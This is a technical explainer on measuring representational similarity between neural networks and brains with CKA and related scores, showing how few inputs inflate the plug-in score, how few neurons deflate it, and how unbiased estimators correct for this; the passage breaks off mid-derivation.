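# Comparing neural representations from few inputs or few neurons: bias in CKA and related measures, and spectral corrections

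## How representations are compared, and what a small sample means

Representational similarity measures score how similarly two systems respond to the same inputs. The systems can be two artificial neural networks, two layers of one network, two regions of a brain, or a network and a brain. An experimenter gives both systems the same photographs or sentences, records how strongly each neuron responds to each one, and computes a single score from the two records, usually between 0 (nothing in common) and 1 (the same up to trivial differences). In an artificial network, a "neuron" is one unit of a layer, and its response is the unit's numerical output. The best-known measure is centered kernel alignment, or CKA.

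Neuroscientists use these scores to rank computer models of vision against recordings from monkey cortex. Machine learning researchers use them to ask whether two networks that started from different random weights learned the same representation. The scores are also the main evidence in the debate over the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that increasingly capable models converge on a common representation of the world. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, trace much of that debate to studies using different scores and settings.

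Experimenters test only some of the possible inputs and often record only some of the neurons. The usual formula for CKA gives values that are too high when there are few inputs and too low when there are few neurons.

### From a table of responses to a score

A representation is a table with one row for each of P inputs and one column for each of N neurons. The example below uses four photographs and two made-up networks, A and B, with two neurons each.

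| Photograph | A, neuron 1 | A, neuron 2 | B, neuron 1 | B, neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black cat | 5 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| White cat | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Black dog | 1 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| White dog | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

In both networks, neuron 1 responds more to cats than to dogs, and neuron 2 responds more to black animals than to white ones. Species affects the responses more than color does in network A, and the reverse is true in network B.

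The first step is column centering, which subtracts each neuron's average over the inputs from its responses. Both neurons in A average 3, and the two in B average 2 and 4, so the centered rows of A are (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1), (−2, −1) and those of B are (1, 2), (1, −2), (−1, 2), (−1, −2).

Next comes the Gram matrix, the P by P table of inner products between the responses to each pair of inputs. (To take the inner product of two rows, multiply them entry by entry and add up.) If X is the centered table of A and Y that of B, the Gram matrices are K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ:

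$$K=\begin{pmatrix}5&3&-3&-5\\3&5&-5&-3\\-3&-5&5&3\\-5&-3&3&5\end{pmatrix},\qquad L=\begin{pmatrix}5&-3&3&-5\\-3&5&-5&3\\3&-5&5&-3\\-5&3&-3&5\end{pmatrix}$$

A positive entry means the network responds similarly to the two photographs, and a negative entry means the responses lie on opposite sides of the average. The entry for the black cat and the white cat is +3 in A and −3 in B, which reflects the same difference in emphasis.

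Gram matrices let us compare networks whose neurons don't match up. Neuron 1 of one network need not correspond to anything in the other, and the two networks may have different numbers of neurons, so it makes no sense to compare the original tables column by column. But both Gram matrices have one row and one column per photograph, in the same order, so they can be compared entry by entry. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, call this their key insight: measure the similarity between inputs inside each network, then compare the two patterns of similarity.

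The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, HSIC, does the comparing. It is the average product of matching entries:

$$\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)=\frac{1}{P^2}\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}$$

Each row of the example contributes 25 − 9 − 9 + 25 = 32, so the four rows sum to 128, and dividing by 16 gives 8. The same number comes from taking the covariance of every neuron in A with every neuron in B, squaring each one and adding the squares. The two cat-versus-dog neurons have covariance 2, the two color neurons have covariance 2, and the mixed pairs have covariance 0, so the sum is 4 + 4 = 8.

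HSIC grows if someone merely turns up the volume of one network, so CKA divides it by what each network scores against itself:

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,K)}\,\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(L,L)}}$$

The squared entries of K add up to 272, so HSIC(K, K) is 17, and so is HSIC(L, L). The CKA of the two networks is therefore 8/17, or about 0.47. Some papers divide by (P − 1)² instead of P², and some also divide the Gram matrix by the number of neurons, but both factors cancel in CKA. *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* (Williams, 2025) describes CKA as a cosine similarity. If each centered Gram matrix is written as one long list of numbers, CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. If A responded only to species and B only to color, the products of corresponding entries would cancel exactly and CKA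 would be 0.

The CKA described so far is called *linear* because it measures the similarity of two inputs by their inner product. Another similarity function, or kernel, can replace the inner product. Kornblith and colleagues tried a common nonlinear kernel, found similar results in most experiments, and mostly used the linear version, as nearly everyone has since.

The score depends heavily on centering. In the example, the alignment of A and B is 0.47 with centering and 0.90 without it. Every raw response in the table is positive, so every inner product is positive too. This alone makes the two Gram matrices somewhat similar, whether or not they share any structure related to cats or dogs.

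Linear CKA was known in statistics long before it was used on neural networks, as a congruence coefficient from 1951 and as the RV coefficient from 1976. In machine learning, it began as a tool for choosing kernels. An alignment score without centering appeared in 2001, and Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012) added centering in *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment*. On one of their five datasets, the centered score had a correlation of 0.95 with a kernel's accuracy, while the uncentered score had a correlation of −0.45. Kornblith and colleagues then applied the measure to network layers. They trained ten copies of one network from different random starting weights and tried to match each layer to its counterpart in the other copies by picking the most similar one. With linear CKA, they matched the right layer 99.3% of the time, compared with at most 45.4% for any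 rival measure.

### What the score ignores

Each input can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. Rotating the cloud of points changes every neuron's responses but preserves every inner product, so the Gram matrix and CKA stay the same. Reordering the neurons is a special case. Multiplying all of a network's responses by ten also leaves CKA unchanged, because the denominator cancels the scaling.

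Stretching some axes more than others can change CKA. Network B is network A with neuron 1's centered responses halved and neuron 2's doubled. This linear map is invertible, so no information is lost, but it lowers CKA from 1 to 0.47.

The next layer of a network could absorb this stretch by adjusting its weights, and the network would still compute exactly the same thing. That is an argument for measures such as canonical correlation analysis, which ignore all invertible linear maps. Kornblith and colleagues argue against such measures with a theorem about small samples. When a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, a measure that ignores these maps gives the same result for every representation whose rows are linearly independent, since some invertible linear map turns any such representation into any other. They also observe that the large patterns of response tend to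 be the same in networks trained from different starting weights, and a measure that ignores stretching discards this information.

The theorem seems decisive for wide layers and few inputs. The empirical point is weaker, because it depends on what one wants to know. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, describe work by Davari and colleagues in which targeted changes raised or lowered CKA more or less at will without changing the network's behavior. CKA measures similarity in the geometry of responses, so a high or low value does not prove whether two networks do the same job in the same way.

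### Eigenvalues, eigenvectors and the participation ratio

A Gram matrix can be described more compactly by its eigenvectors and eigenvalues, and most of the theory of small samples uses this description. An eigenvector is a pattern across the inputs, with one number per input, that the matrix scales without changing its direction. Its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. For a representation, each eigenvector is an independent way in which the network's responses differ across the inputs, and its eigenvalue is the amount of response variation along that pattern.

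In the example, the pattern (1, 1, −1, −1), which separates cats from dogs, is an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue 16, because multiplying it by K gives (16, 16, −16, −16). The pattern (1, −1, 1, −1), which separates black from white, is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 4. The other two eigenvalues are 0 because two neurons can distinguish the inputs in at most two independent ways. B has the same eigenvectors with the eigenvalues swapped, 4 for species and 16 for color.

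CKA has an exact expression in these terms, which Kornblith and colleagues give. Let λᵢ and uᵢ be the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of K, each eigenvector scaled to length 1, and μₐ and wₐ those of L. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,a}\lambda_i\,\mu_a\,\langle u_i,w_a\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_a\mu_a^2}}$$

The squared inner product ⟨uᵢ, wₐ⟩² is the overlap of two eigenvectors. It is 1 if they point along the same line and 0 if they are perpendicular. CKA compares every distinction in one network with every distinction in the other, and weights each overlap by how strongly the two networks make those distinctions. For A and B, the numerator is 16 × 4 + 4 × 16 = 128 and the denominator is 272, which again gives 0.47. Errors in either the eigenvalues or the eigenvectors estimated from a sample can therefore distort the score.

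How many distinctions does a representation make? Counting the nonzero eigenvalues is the strict answer and not a very useful one, since a vanishingly small eigenvalue counts as much as a huge one. The participation ratio is a softer count:

$$\gamma=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

If D eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, γ is exactly D. Network A has eigenvalues 16 and 4, so γ = 20²/272, or about 1.5. It is below 2 because color matters less than species. In real data, the γ largest eigenvalues typically account for 70 to 80% of the variance, according to earlier work cited in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025).

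### Two ways to have too little data

An experimenter's table is a small part of a much larger one. Its rows are a sample because nobody can show a network every possible natural image. Its columns are often a sample too, because an electrode array reaches only a small fraction of the neurons in a brain region. In *Centered Kernel Distance*, Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) model both as random samples. The experimenter draws P inputs at random, uses the same inputs for both systems, and separately draws some neurons from each system. They acknowledge that this is an idealization for brains, where an experimenter cannot really pick neurons independently and at random.

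The population value of a score is what one would get from the full table, with all the inputs and neurons from which the observed ones came. For HSIC the sum over pairs of photographs becomes an expectation,

$$\mathrm{HSIC}_{\text{pop}}=\mathbb{E}_{x,x'}\left[k_A(x,x')\,k_B(x,x')\right]$$

where x and x′ are two independent random inputs and k_A(x, x′) is the centered inner product of A's responses to them, averaged over all of A's neurons. Population CKA is the same ratio as before with these expectations in it. Papers do differ over what the full table includes. Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025), in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, hold the set of inputs fixed and treat only the neurons as a sample, so their population value is the score on those same P inputs with every neuron present. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation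 Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, let both inputs and neurons vary.

An estimator is a rule for guessing the population value from the observed table. The obvious one, the plug-in estimator, applies the definition to the observed data as if they were the full table. The calculation with cats and dogs used this estimator.

An estimator can go wrong in two ways. Suppose many laboratories repeat the same experiment, each with its own random draw of inputs and neurons. Their guesses will scatter, and the variance is the average squared distance of the guesses from their own mean. Their mean may also miss the population value, and the gap is the bias. If θ is the population value and θ̂ the guess, the average squared error splits neatly:

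$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat\theta-\theta)^2\right]=\left(\mathbb{E}[\hat\theta]-\theta\right)^2+\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta)$$

The first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance. Variance is easier to handle because it is visible as scatter across repeated estimates and shrinks when they are averaged. Bias remains after averaging, so many laboratories with the same bias can agree closely on a wrong value.

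The participation ratio makes a good example, because a simple rule describes its plug-in estimate. Chun and colleagues show in their paper on dimensionality that, if all inputs evoke responses of about the same overall size, the same holds across neurons, and the numbers involved are large,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\hat\gamma}\right]\approx\frac{1}{P}+\frac{1}{N}+\frac{1}{\gamma}$$

If a brain region's true γ is 100 and a laboratory records 100 neurons while showing 200 images, the right-hand side is 0.005 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.025, so the estimate is about 40. Another laboratory using the same numbers of different neurons and images will also get about 40. If the first laboratory shows 20,000 images instead, the estimate rises to about 50, but more images can't raise it further because the 1/N term stays the same. Recording more neurons likewise can't make up for showing too few images.

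Whether a sample is small depends on the dimensionality of what is being sampled, not just on P and N. If the region's true γ were 5 instead of 100, the same rule would give an estimate of about 4.7 for the original 100 neurons and 200 images, which is close enough for most purposes.

Having too few inputs or too few neurons is a different problem from noise. A real neuron responds a little differently each time the same picture is shown. Repeating the picture helps with that variation, but it doesn't add rows or columns to the table.

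### Where each shortage turns up

The ratio q = P/N shows roughly whether a dataset is short of inputs or neurons. A large q means many inputs per neuron, as in recordings from individual brain cells. One dataset that Kang and colleagues use has 103 neurons from V2, an early visual area of the monkey brain, and they cut it to 20 to see how the scores change. Large projects record from more sites, but q can still be large. The recordings that Chun and colleagues analyze cover 20,000 images, with 1,046 electrodes in one monkey and 960 in the other, spread over three visual areas, so q is about 20 for each monkey. Each electrode also records an average over the cells near its tip.

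Brain imaging tends to have the opposite problem. A scanner measures a great many small volumes of brain, and scanner time is expensive, so the table usually has far more columns than rows. Murphy and colleagues compared vision networks with functional MRI data using 720 images, one for each object class in the experiment.

Language models are wide as well. *What Survives Distillation?* (2026) studies GPT-2 and a smaller model trained to imitate it, using 1,000 short stories and layers of 768 units, so q is about 1.3. That is high for the field, but the study still uses a corrected estimator. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 16 language models on 800 reasoning problems with the plain CKA formula. They split the problems by difficulty, with 201 in the hard group and 224 in the easy group. Mistral-7B, one of the mid-sized models, has layers 4,096 units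 wide, so q is about 0.05 for each of these groups. The smallest group contained the five problems that every model solved. It scored 0.912, higher than both the hard and easy groups, which Usama and Chang attribute partly to the small sample size.

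## Few inputs: why unrelated representations look alike

With only two inputs, the usual CKA formula gives a perfect score to any two representations, even a vision network's and a table of random numbers. Centering turns the two rows of a representation matrix into exact opposites, so the Gram matrix has a positive number c on its diagonal and −c elsewhere. Every representation therefore has the same Gram matrix up to scale, which CKA ignores. Five inputs, the size of Usama and Chang's smallest group, leave only a little more room for two models to differ.

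More inputs reduce the inflation, but the number needed depends on the representations, and a few hundred can be far too few for wide layers.

### Each input compared with itself

The pairs that plug-in HSIC averages over include each input paired with itself. Chun and colleagues separate the two cases:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}}=\frac{1}{P^2}\sum_{i\neq j}K_{ij}L_{ij}+\frac{1}{P^2}\sum_{i}K_{ii}L_{ii}$$

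The population value has no term corresponding to the sum on the right, because two random draws from all natural images would practically never be the same image.

When two representations are unrelated, the off-diagonal products mostly cancel. Network A may respond similarly to two photographs while network B responds to them in opposite ways, and the reverse happens about as often. The diagonal products can't cancel, because K_ii is the squared length of A's response to input i, which is always positive, and so is L_ii. In the example with cats and dogs, the four diagonal products added up to 100 and the other twelve to 28, for a total of 128.

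Only P of the P² entries lie on the diagonal, so the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/P. But diagonal entries can be much larger than the others. In a layer of 4,096 neurons whose responses are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, a diagonal entry of the Gram matrix is the sum of 4,096 squares that average 1, so it is about 4,096. An off-diagonal entry is the sum of 4,096 products of random sign, so its typical size is only about 64, the square root of 4,096. When these entries are multiplied by the matching entries of another such layer, a diagonal product is about 4,096 times as large as a typical off-diagonal one.

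### How high the chance score goes

These sizes are enough to work out the score of two unrelated Gaussian representations with P inputs and N_A and N_B neurons. Their population CKA is 0. In the numerator, the P diagonal products add up to about P N_A N_B, and the rest roughly cancel. In the denominator, HSIC(K, K) involves squares, which never cancel. The diagonal contributes about P N_A², and the roughly P² off-diagonal entries contribute about N_A each, which makes P N_A²(1 + P/N_A) in total. The same goes for L. Dividing gives

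$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{chance}}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{\left(1+\dfrac{P}{N_A}\right)\left(1+\dfrac{P}{N_B}\right)}}$$

which Chun and colleagues state for the case where P, N_A and N_B are all large.

| Inputs | Neurons in each representation | Plug-in CKA of unrelated representations |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1,000 | 0.05 |
| 1,024 | 1,024 | 0.50 |
| 720 | 4,096 | 0.85 |
| 200 | 4,096 | 0.95 |

A score of 0.95 from 200 sentences and two layers of 4,096 units might not indicate any similarity between the layers. Recording more neurons from both systems pushes the chance score closer to 1, and only using more inputs lowers it.

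Real responses are not independent noise, though, and neurons in the same layer tend to vary together. A more general result, which Josse and Holmes (2013), in *Tests of independence and Beyond*, take from earlier statistical work, covers any pair of tables. Keep both tables as they are, but shuffle which row of one goes with which row of the other. Averaged over all possible shuffles, the plug-in score is exactly

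$$\frac{\sqrt{\hat\gamma_A\,\hat\gamma_B}}{P-1}$$

where the two γ̂ are the participation ratios computed from the observed tables. Chance similarity depends on how many dimensions each representation uses compared with the number of inputs. Two Gaussian layers of 4,096 neurons, seen through 200 inputs, each have a measured participation ratio of about 190 out of a possible 199, which gives the 0.95 in the table. If two real layers of the same width had measured participation ratios of 10, the chance score would be 10/199, or about 0.05. The Gaussian formula is therefore closer to a worst case than to a typical one, and the width of a layer alone doesn't tell us how badly a published score is inflated.

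For the cats and dogs, both participation ratios are about 1.47 and P − 1 is 3, so the chance score is 0.49. The actual score was 0.47, so networks A and B are slightly less alike than they would be, on average, if the photographs were shuffled for one of them. The score is correct if only these four photographs matter, but it is no evidence that the networks represent photographs in general similarly.

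### Dropping the diagonal

Biologists ran into this problem well before machine learning researchers, when they used the RV coefficient, an older name for linear CKA, to compare tables of gene activity with a handful of samples and thousands of genes. *A general index for linear and nonlinear correlations* (Yao, Zhang and Zou, 2020) describes one such study in which almost all the scores were high. Smilde, van Erk and colleagues had already worked out the score for random tables in *Matrix correlations for high-dimensional data* (2009). Their formula is nearly the same as the one above, and they traced the inflation to the diagonals.

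Their remedy was to set the diagonals to zero. If K̃ and L̃ are the centered Gram matrices without their diagonals, the modified coefficient is

$$\mathrm{RV}_2=\frac{\sum_{i\neq j}\tilde K_{ij}\tilde L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i\neq j}\tilde K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i\neq j}\tilde L_{ij}^2}}$$

Smilde and colleagues tested RV2 on simulated tables with 20 samples and 100 variables each, starting with unrelated tables and gradually increasing the correlation between them. According to Josse and Holmes, RV2 rose from 0 to 1, while the original coefficient rose only from 0.85 to 0.99. A reader who saw only the 0.85 would surely have thought the unrelated tables were strongly similar.

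*The effect of task and training on intermediate representations* (Thompson, Bengio and Schönwiesner, 2019) brought RV2 to deep networks in the same year that Kornblith and colleagues popularized CKA. The paper compared speech recognition networks using an hour of English speech. One network started from the weights of a Dutch network and was then trained on English, with its early layers frozen soon after training began. RV2 correctly showed that those early layers resembled the Dutch network more than an English one. This shows that RV2 behaves sensibly on deep networks when inputs are plentiful, but it was probably not a hard test of the correction, because the recordings gave 23,582 values per unit even after downsampling.

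Dropping the diagonal reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. Josse and Holmes report that Mayer and colleagues found RV2 to be biased even for unrelated data. Centering is one cause. Each row of a centered Gram matrix sums to zero, so a large positive number on the diagonal forces the other entries in the row to be negative on average. This happens in both matrices, which makes their off-diagonal entries somewhat alike. For the cats and dogs, RV2 is 28/172, or 0.16, which is better than 0.47 but still above zero.

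The leftover bias is small in many settings but severe in some. For two unrelated Gaussian layers of 4,096 neurons with centered columns, RV2 averages about 0.09 with 200 inputs and about 0.92 with 20.

### Using each input only once

Song, Smola and colleagues (2007), in *Supervised Feature Selection via Dependence Estimation*, had already removed both sources of bias. They were working on a different problem, choosing which variables to feed to a classifier, and wanted to use HSIC to measure how strongly a set of variables depends on the labels.

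Their derivation avoids the sample average altogether. Let k(x, x′) and l(x, x′) be the inner products of the two systems' raw responses, before any centering. Writing out the centering in the definition of HSIC gives three terms:

$$\mathrm{HSIC}_{\text{pop}}=\mathbb{E}\left[k(x,x')\,l(x,x')\right]-2\,\mathbb{E}\left[k(x,x')\,l(x,x'')\right]+\mathbb{E}\left[k(x,x')\right]\mathbb{E}\left[l(x'',x''')\right]$$

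Here x, x′, x″ and x‴ are independent random inputs. The terms involve two, three and four of them.

We can estimate each expectation without bias from the P observed inputs by averaging the product over every way of filling its slots with *different* inputs. Distinct inputs are independent draws, so each product has the right expectation, and so does their average. This kind of average is called a U-statistic.

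Adding up every set of four distinct inputs one by one would take forever, since 1,000 inputs form nearly a trillion ordered sets of four. Matrix sums give the same totals quickly. Let K̃ and L̃ now be the *raw* Gram matrices with zeros on the diagonal, and let **1** be a column of P ones. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
\sum_{i,j\ \text{distinct}}K_{ij}L_{ij}&=\mathrm{tr}(\tilde K\tilde L)\\
\sum_{i,j,q\ \text{distinct}}K_{ij}L_{iq}&=\mathbf 1^\top\tilde K\tilde L\mathbf 1-\mathrm{tr}(\tilde K\tilde L)\\
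\sum_{i,j,q,r\ \text{distinct}}K_{ij}L_{qr}&=(\mathbf 1^\top\tilde K\mathbf 1)(\mathbf 1^\top\tilde L\mathbf 1)-4\,\mathbf 1^\top\tilde K\tilde L\mathbf 1+2\,\mathrm{tr}(\tilde K\tilde L)
\end{aligned}$$

The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and tr(K̃L̃) is the sum of the products of matching entries in K̃ and L̃. The subtractions remove terms in which an input repeats. In the middle line, the full sum over i, j and q includes terms where j and q are the same input, and these add up to tr(K̃L̃). In the last line, the pair (i, j) can share an input with the pair (q, r) in four ways, so the formula subtracts four sums, one for each. This subtracts the terms where the pairs share both inputs twice, so the final term adds them back once.

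Dividing each sum by its number of terms, which is P(P − 1) for pairs, P(P − 1)(P − 2) for triples and P(P − 1)(P − 2)(P − 3) for sets of four, and collecting everything gives the estimator:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}}_{S}=\frac{1}{P(P-3)}\left[\mathrm{tr}(\tilde K\tilde L)+\frac{(\mathbf 1^\top\tilde K\mathbf 1)(\mathbf 1^\top\tilde L\mathbf 1)}{(P-1)(P-2)}-\frac{2}{P-2}\,\mathbf 1^\top\tilde K\tilde L\mathbf 1\right]$$

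The unbiased HSIC estimator needs at least four inputs and takes hardly more computing than the plug-in formula. Using it for all three HSIC terms in CKA gives input-corrected CKA, which most papers call debiased or unbiased CKA.

Many researchers compute the same thing in a more compact way, due to Székely and Rizzo, which Murphy and colleagues spell out. Zero the diagonal, then center with slightly different divisors:

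$$K^{U}_{ij}=\tilde K_{ij}-\frac{1}{P-2}\sum_{l}\tilde K_{il}-\frac{1}{P-2}\sum_{l}\tilde K_{lj}+\frac{1}{(P-1)(P-2)}\sum_{l,m}\tilde K_{lm}\qquad(i\neq j)$$

The diagonal stays at zero, and the off-diagonal entries in each row now sum to zero, so they are no longer negative on average. The estimator is the sum of products of matching entries, divided by P(P − 3). *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026), a study of language models, uses this form as its main measure.

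In the example, recentering adds 5/3 to every off-diagonal entry, so the values 3, −3 and −5 become 14/3, −4/3 and −10/3. The products of A's and B's corresponding entries add up to −5.33 over the whole matrix, and the squares of each network's entries add up to 138.67. Input-corrected CKA is therefore −5.33/138.67, or about −0.04.

Subtracting the shuffle average from the original sum of products also gives −5.33. That average, taken over all shuffles, is 20 × 20/3 = 133.33, and the observed sum is 128. The two calculations agree exactly whenever all inputs evoke centered responses of the same overall size, as they do here.

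#### Why the score can fall below zero

Plug-in HSIC is a sum of squared covariances, so it can't be negative. When two representations are unrelated, an unbiased estimator must average 0 over many experiments, so some of its estimates must be negative unless all of them are exactly 0. Input-corrected CKA therefore runs from −1 to 1. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) explains that a value near zero means no more agreement than chance would produce, so a value of −0.04 doesn't mean that two networks organize the world in opposite ways.

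An estimator that is right on average can still be far off for a particular set of inputs. A random draw of four photographs would seldom cover each combination of species and color exactly once, as these four do, and four inputs are too few to draw conclusions from with any estimator. Song and colleagues prove that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√P. For similarities between 0 and 1, however, their bound guarantees with 95% confidence only that an estimate from 200 inputs lies within about 1.1 of the truth, a margin wider than the whole range of similarities. In practice the errors are usually much smaller.

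CKA also divides one estimate by the square root of the product of two others, and this ratio can be biased even when all three estimates are unbiased. Xiong and colleagues prove that CKA has no unbiased estimator. The bias from taking a ratio matters little for unrelated representations, because an unbiased numerator averages zero.

### Working in batches

The correction has a practical benefit as well. Comparing every layer of a large network with every other layer on a full test set means keeping an enormous number of responses in memory. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, split the test set into small random batches instead. They compute HSIC in each batch and average before dividing:

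$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{minibatch}}=\frac{\frac1m\sum_{t=1}^{m}\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}}_S(K_t,L_t)}{\sqrt{\frac1m\sum_{t=1}^{m}\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}}_S(K_t,K_t)}\,\sqrt{\frac1m\sum_{t=1}^{m}\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}}_S(L_t,L_t)}}$$

K_t and L_t are the Gram matrices of batch t, and m is the number of batches. The experiments used batches of 256 images and ten passes through the test set, reshuffled each time.

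Averaging over batches would not remove the bias of the plug-in estimator, because every batch of 256 inputs has the same bias. Two unrelated Gaussian layers of 16,384 units would score about 0.98 in batches of 256, however many batches were averaged, but 0.62 on 10,000 images at once. The score would therefore depend on batch size, which is limited by the computer's memory.

With Song's estimator, batch size does not bias the estimate of HSIC. The estimator averages over sets of four distinct inputs, and when a dataset is split at random, every set of four has the same chance of landing in one batch. Nguyen and colleagues use this to prove that the average HSIC across batches approaches the value for the whole dataset as the number of random splits grows. Small batches make the estimate somewhat less precise, but more passes through the data can make up for this.

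They applied the method to image classifiers of different depths and widths. In networks that were large relative to their training data, long runs of consecutive layers had almost the same representation, which appeared as a bright square in the chart of layer-by-layer scores. In those layers a single eigenvector accounted for most of the variance, and removing it made the square nearly disappear. This similarity doesn't seem to result from using too few inputs, because a representation with one dominant eigenvector has a participation ratio close to 1, so its chance score with 256 inputs would be tiny even without the correction.

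### Brain recordings with random and shuffled controls

The uncorrected score causes the most problems in brain imaging, where datasets have few inputs and many measurements per input. Murphy and colleagues tested the size of the effect, first on random numbers and then on human brain data.

Murphy and colleagues compared a random reference table of 1,024 inputs by 1,024 features with other random tables that had the same number of inputs and between 10 and 250,000 features. Plug-in CKA rose with the number of features, while RV2 and input-corrected CKA stayed near zero. The chance formula puts the plug-in score at about 0.07 for 10 features, 0.50 for 1,024 and 0.71 for 250,000. They write that random data can drive the score to its maximum, but this is true only if both tables have many more features than inputs. With a square reference table, the score levels off at 1/√2, or about 0.71.

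The brain data came from THINGS, a public collection of brain responses to photographs of everyday objects. Some participants viewed the photographs during fMRI, which measures blood flow in small volumes of brain called voxels. Others viewed them during magnetoencephalography (MEG), which uses sensors around the head to measure the magnetic fields produced by brain activity. Murphy and colleagues used three participants from each group, with 720 images for fMRI and 1,854 for MEG. They compared the recordings with the layers of two image classifiers, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, the second of which is modeled on the stages of the primate visual system.

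Every comparison had three conditions. In the matched condition, each row of brain data was paired with the network's response to the same image. In the shuffled condition, the rows of brain data were in random order, which breaks the link to the images but keeps everything else about the recordings. In the random condition, a matrix of Gaussian noise with the same dimensions replaced the brain data.

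| Condition | Plug-in CKA | Input-corrected CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Matched, fMRI | Slightly above shuffled in areas that respond like the network, otherwise almost equal | Small but positive in some areas |
| Matched, MEG | Equal to shuffled | About zero |
| Shuffled | Clearly positive, rising through the layers | About zero |
| Random | High | About zero |

Shuffling the images left nearly all of the plug-in score intact for both kinds of recording. A laboratory that computed only this score on matched data would have seen a fairly high number that rose through the layers, and might have taken the rise as meaningful.

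The plug-in score also makes brain areas of different sizes hard to compare. The primary visual cortex, V1, had 997 voxels on average across the three participants, and the left fusiform face area had 112. With 720 images, noise with as many voxels as V1 scores about twice as high against any given network layer as noise with as many voxels as the face area. Adding time points raises MEG scores in the same way. If an experimenter includes ten moments from each of 39 sensors instead of one, the score for pure noise almost triples.

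The corrected fMRI scores matched earlier reports that early visual areas resemble early network layers and later areas resemble later ones. Murphy and colleagues then shuffled a growing share of the rows for V1 and for the left parahippocampal place area, a region that responds to scenes. The V1 scores for the first layers of ResNet18 fell gradually as the share increased. The scores for the place area didn't change, which fits the lack of alignment between that area and those layers in the corrected scores before shuffling.

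Murphy and colleagues suggest that shuffled brain data scores differently from noise because plug-in CKA picks up a general structure of neural data, one that looks like fMRI whichever image the person saw. The result on shuffling from the RV literature allows a simpler explanation. Shuffling rows doesn't change a representation's eigenvalues, so the shuffled score depends only on the number of images and the two participation ratios. Brain responses vary together and use fewer dimensions than independent noise, and that alone would make them score lower than noise, whether or not they resemble the network's responses.

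The practical advice holds under either explanation. Murphy and colleagues note that several studies relating networks to brains don't report whether they used the corrected version of CKA, including one that trained networks to raise their CKA with recordings from monkeys.

The MEG result is harder to interpret. After correction, the MEG data showed no alignment with either network, and Murphy and colleagues suspect that different preprocessing or more data would reveal some. They also suggest that the fMRI scores are small because there were only 720 images. That seems unlikely to be the main reason, since having too few images makes a corrected estimate noisier but doesn't lower it much on average. Noise in the recordings can lower the score, and so can recording too few neurons, which Song's estimator does not correct for.

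## Few neurons: why matching representations look different

Suppose an experimenter shows a monkey thousands of photographs, records two neurons from the same brain region, and treats each neuron as a separate representation. The CKA between them is then the squared correlation between their responses. Neurons in one region mostly respond to different things, so the score will usually be close to 0. Yet both neurons are samples of the same population, whose CKA with itself is 1.

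The remaining error comes from having too few neurons, and it affects nearly every electrode recording. Showing more photographs doesn't reduce it. Song's estimator doesn't either, because it removes a different error, which is already negligible with thousands of photographs.

### Each neuron compared with itself

When inputs are plentiful, HSIC is the sum of the squared covariances between the neurons of A and the neurons of B. Dividing each Gram matrix by its number of neurons turns the sum into an average, which makes samples of different sizes comparable:

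$$\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)=\frac{1}{N_A N_B}\sum_{n,m}\mathrm{cov}(a_n,b_m)^2$$

Here a_n is the list of responses of neuron n in A, and b_m is the same for neuron m in B. If the experimenter draws the neurons at random and separately from each system, every pair in this average is a random pair, so the average, and therefore the numerator of CKA, is unbiased however few neurons there are.

The denominator contains HSIC(K, K), which averages over pairs of neurons that both come from A. Of those N_A² pairs, N_A pair a neuron with itself. A neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, which is usually much larger than its covariance with another neuron. In a very large population, two random draws would practically never pick the same neuron, so such pairs have practically no effect on the population value. In a small sample, they make HSIC(K, K) too large, and because CKA divides by it, the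 score is too low.

In a hypothetical brain region, half of the neurons respond only to species and half only to color, all with variance 1. Two randomly chosen neurons have a squared covariance of 1 if they are of the same kind and 0 otherwise, so the population self-term is 0.5. If a laboratory records two neurons, two of the four pairs match a neuron with itself and contribute 1 each, and the other two contribute 0.5 each on average, so the estimated self-term averages 0.75. If a second laboratory records another two neurons from the same region, the numerator averages 0.5 and the denominator is about 0.75, so the region scores about 0.67 when compared with itself.

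The general case works the same way. If every neuron has variance 1, the average squared covariance between two random neurons is 1/γ, where γ is the participation ratio of the whole population. (In the imaginary region γ is 2.) A fraction 1/N of the pairs contribute 1 and the rest contribute 1/γ on average, so

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{HSIC}(K,K)\right]=\frac1N+\left(1-\frac1N\right)\frac1\gamma=\frac1\gamma\left(1+\frac{\gamma-1}{N}\right)$$

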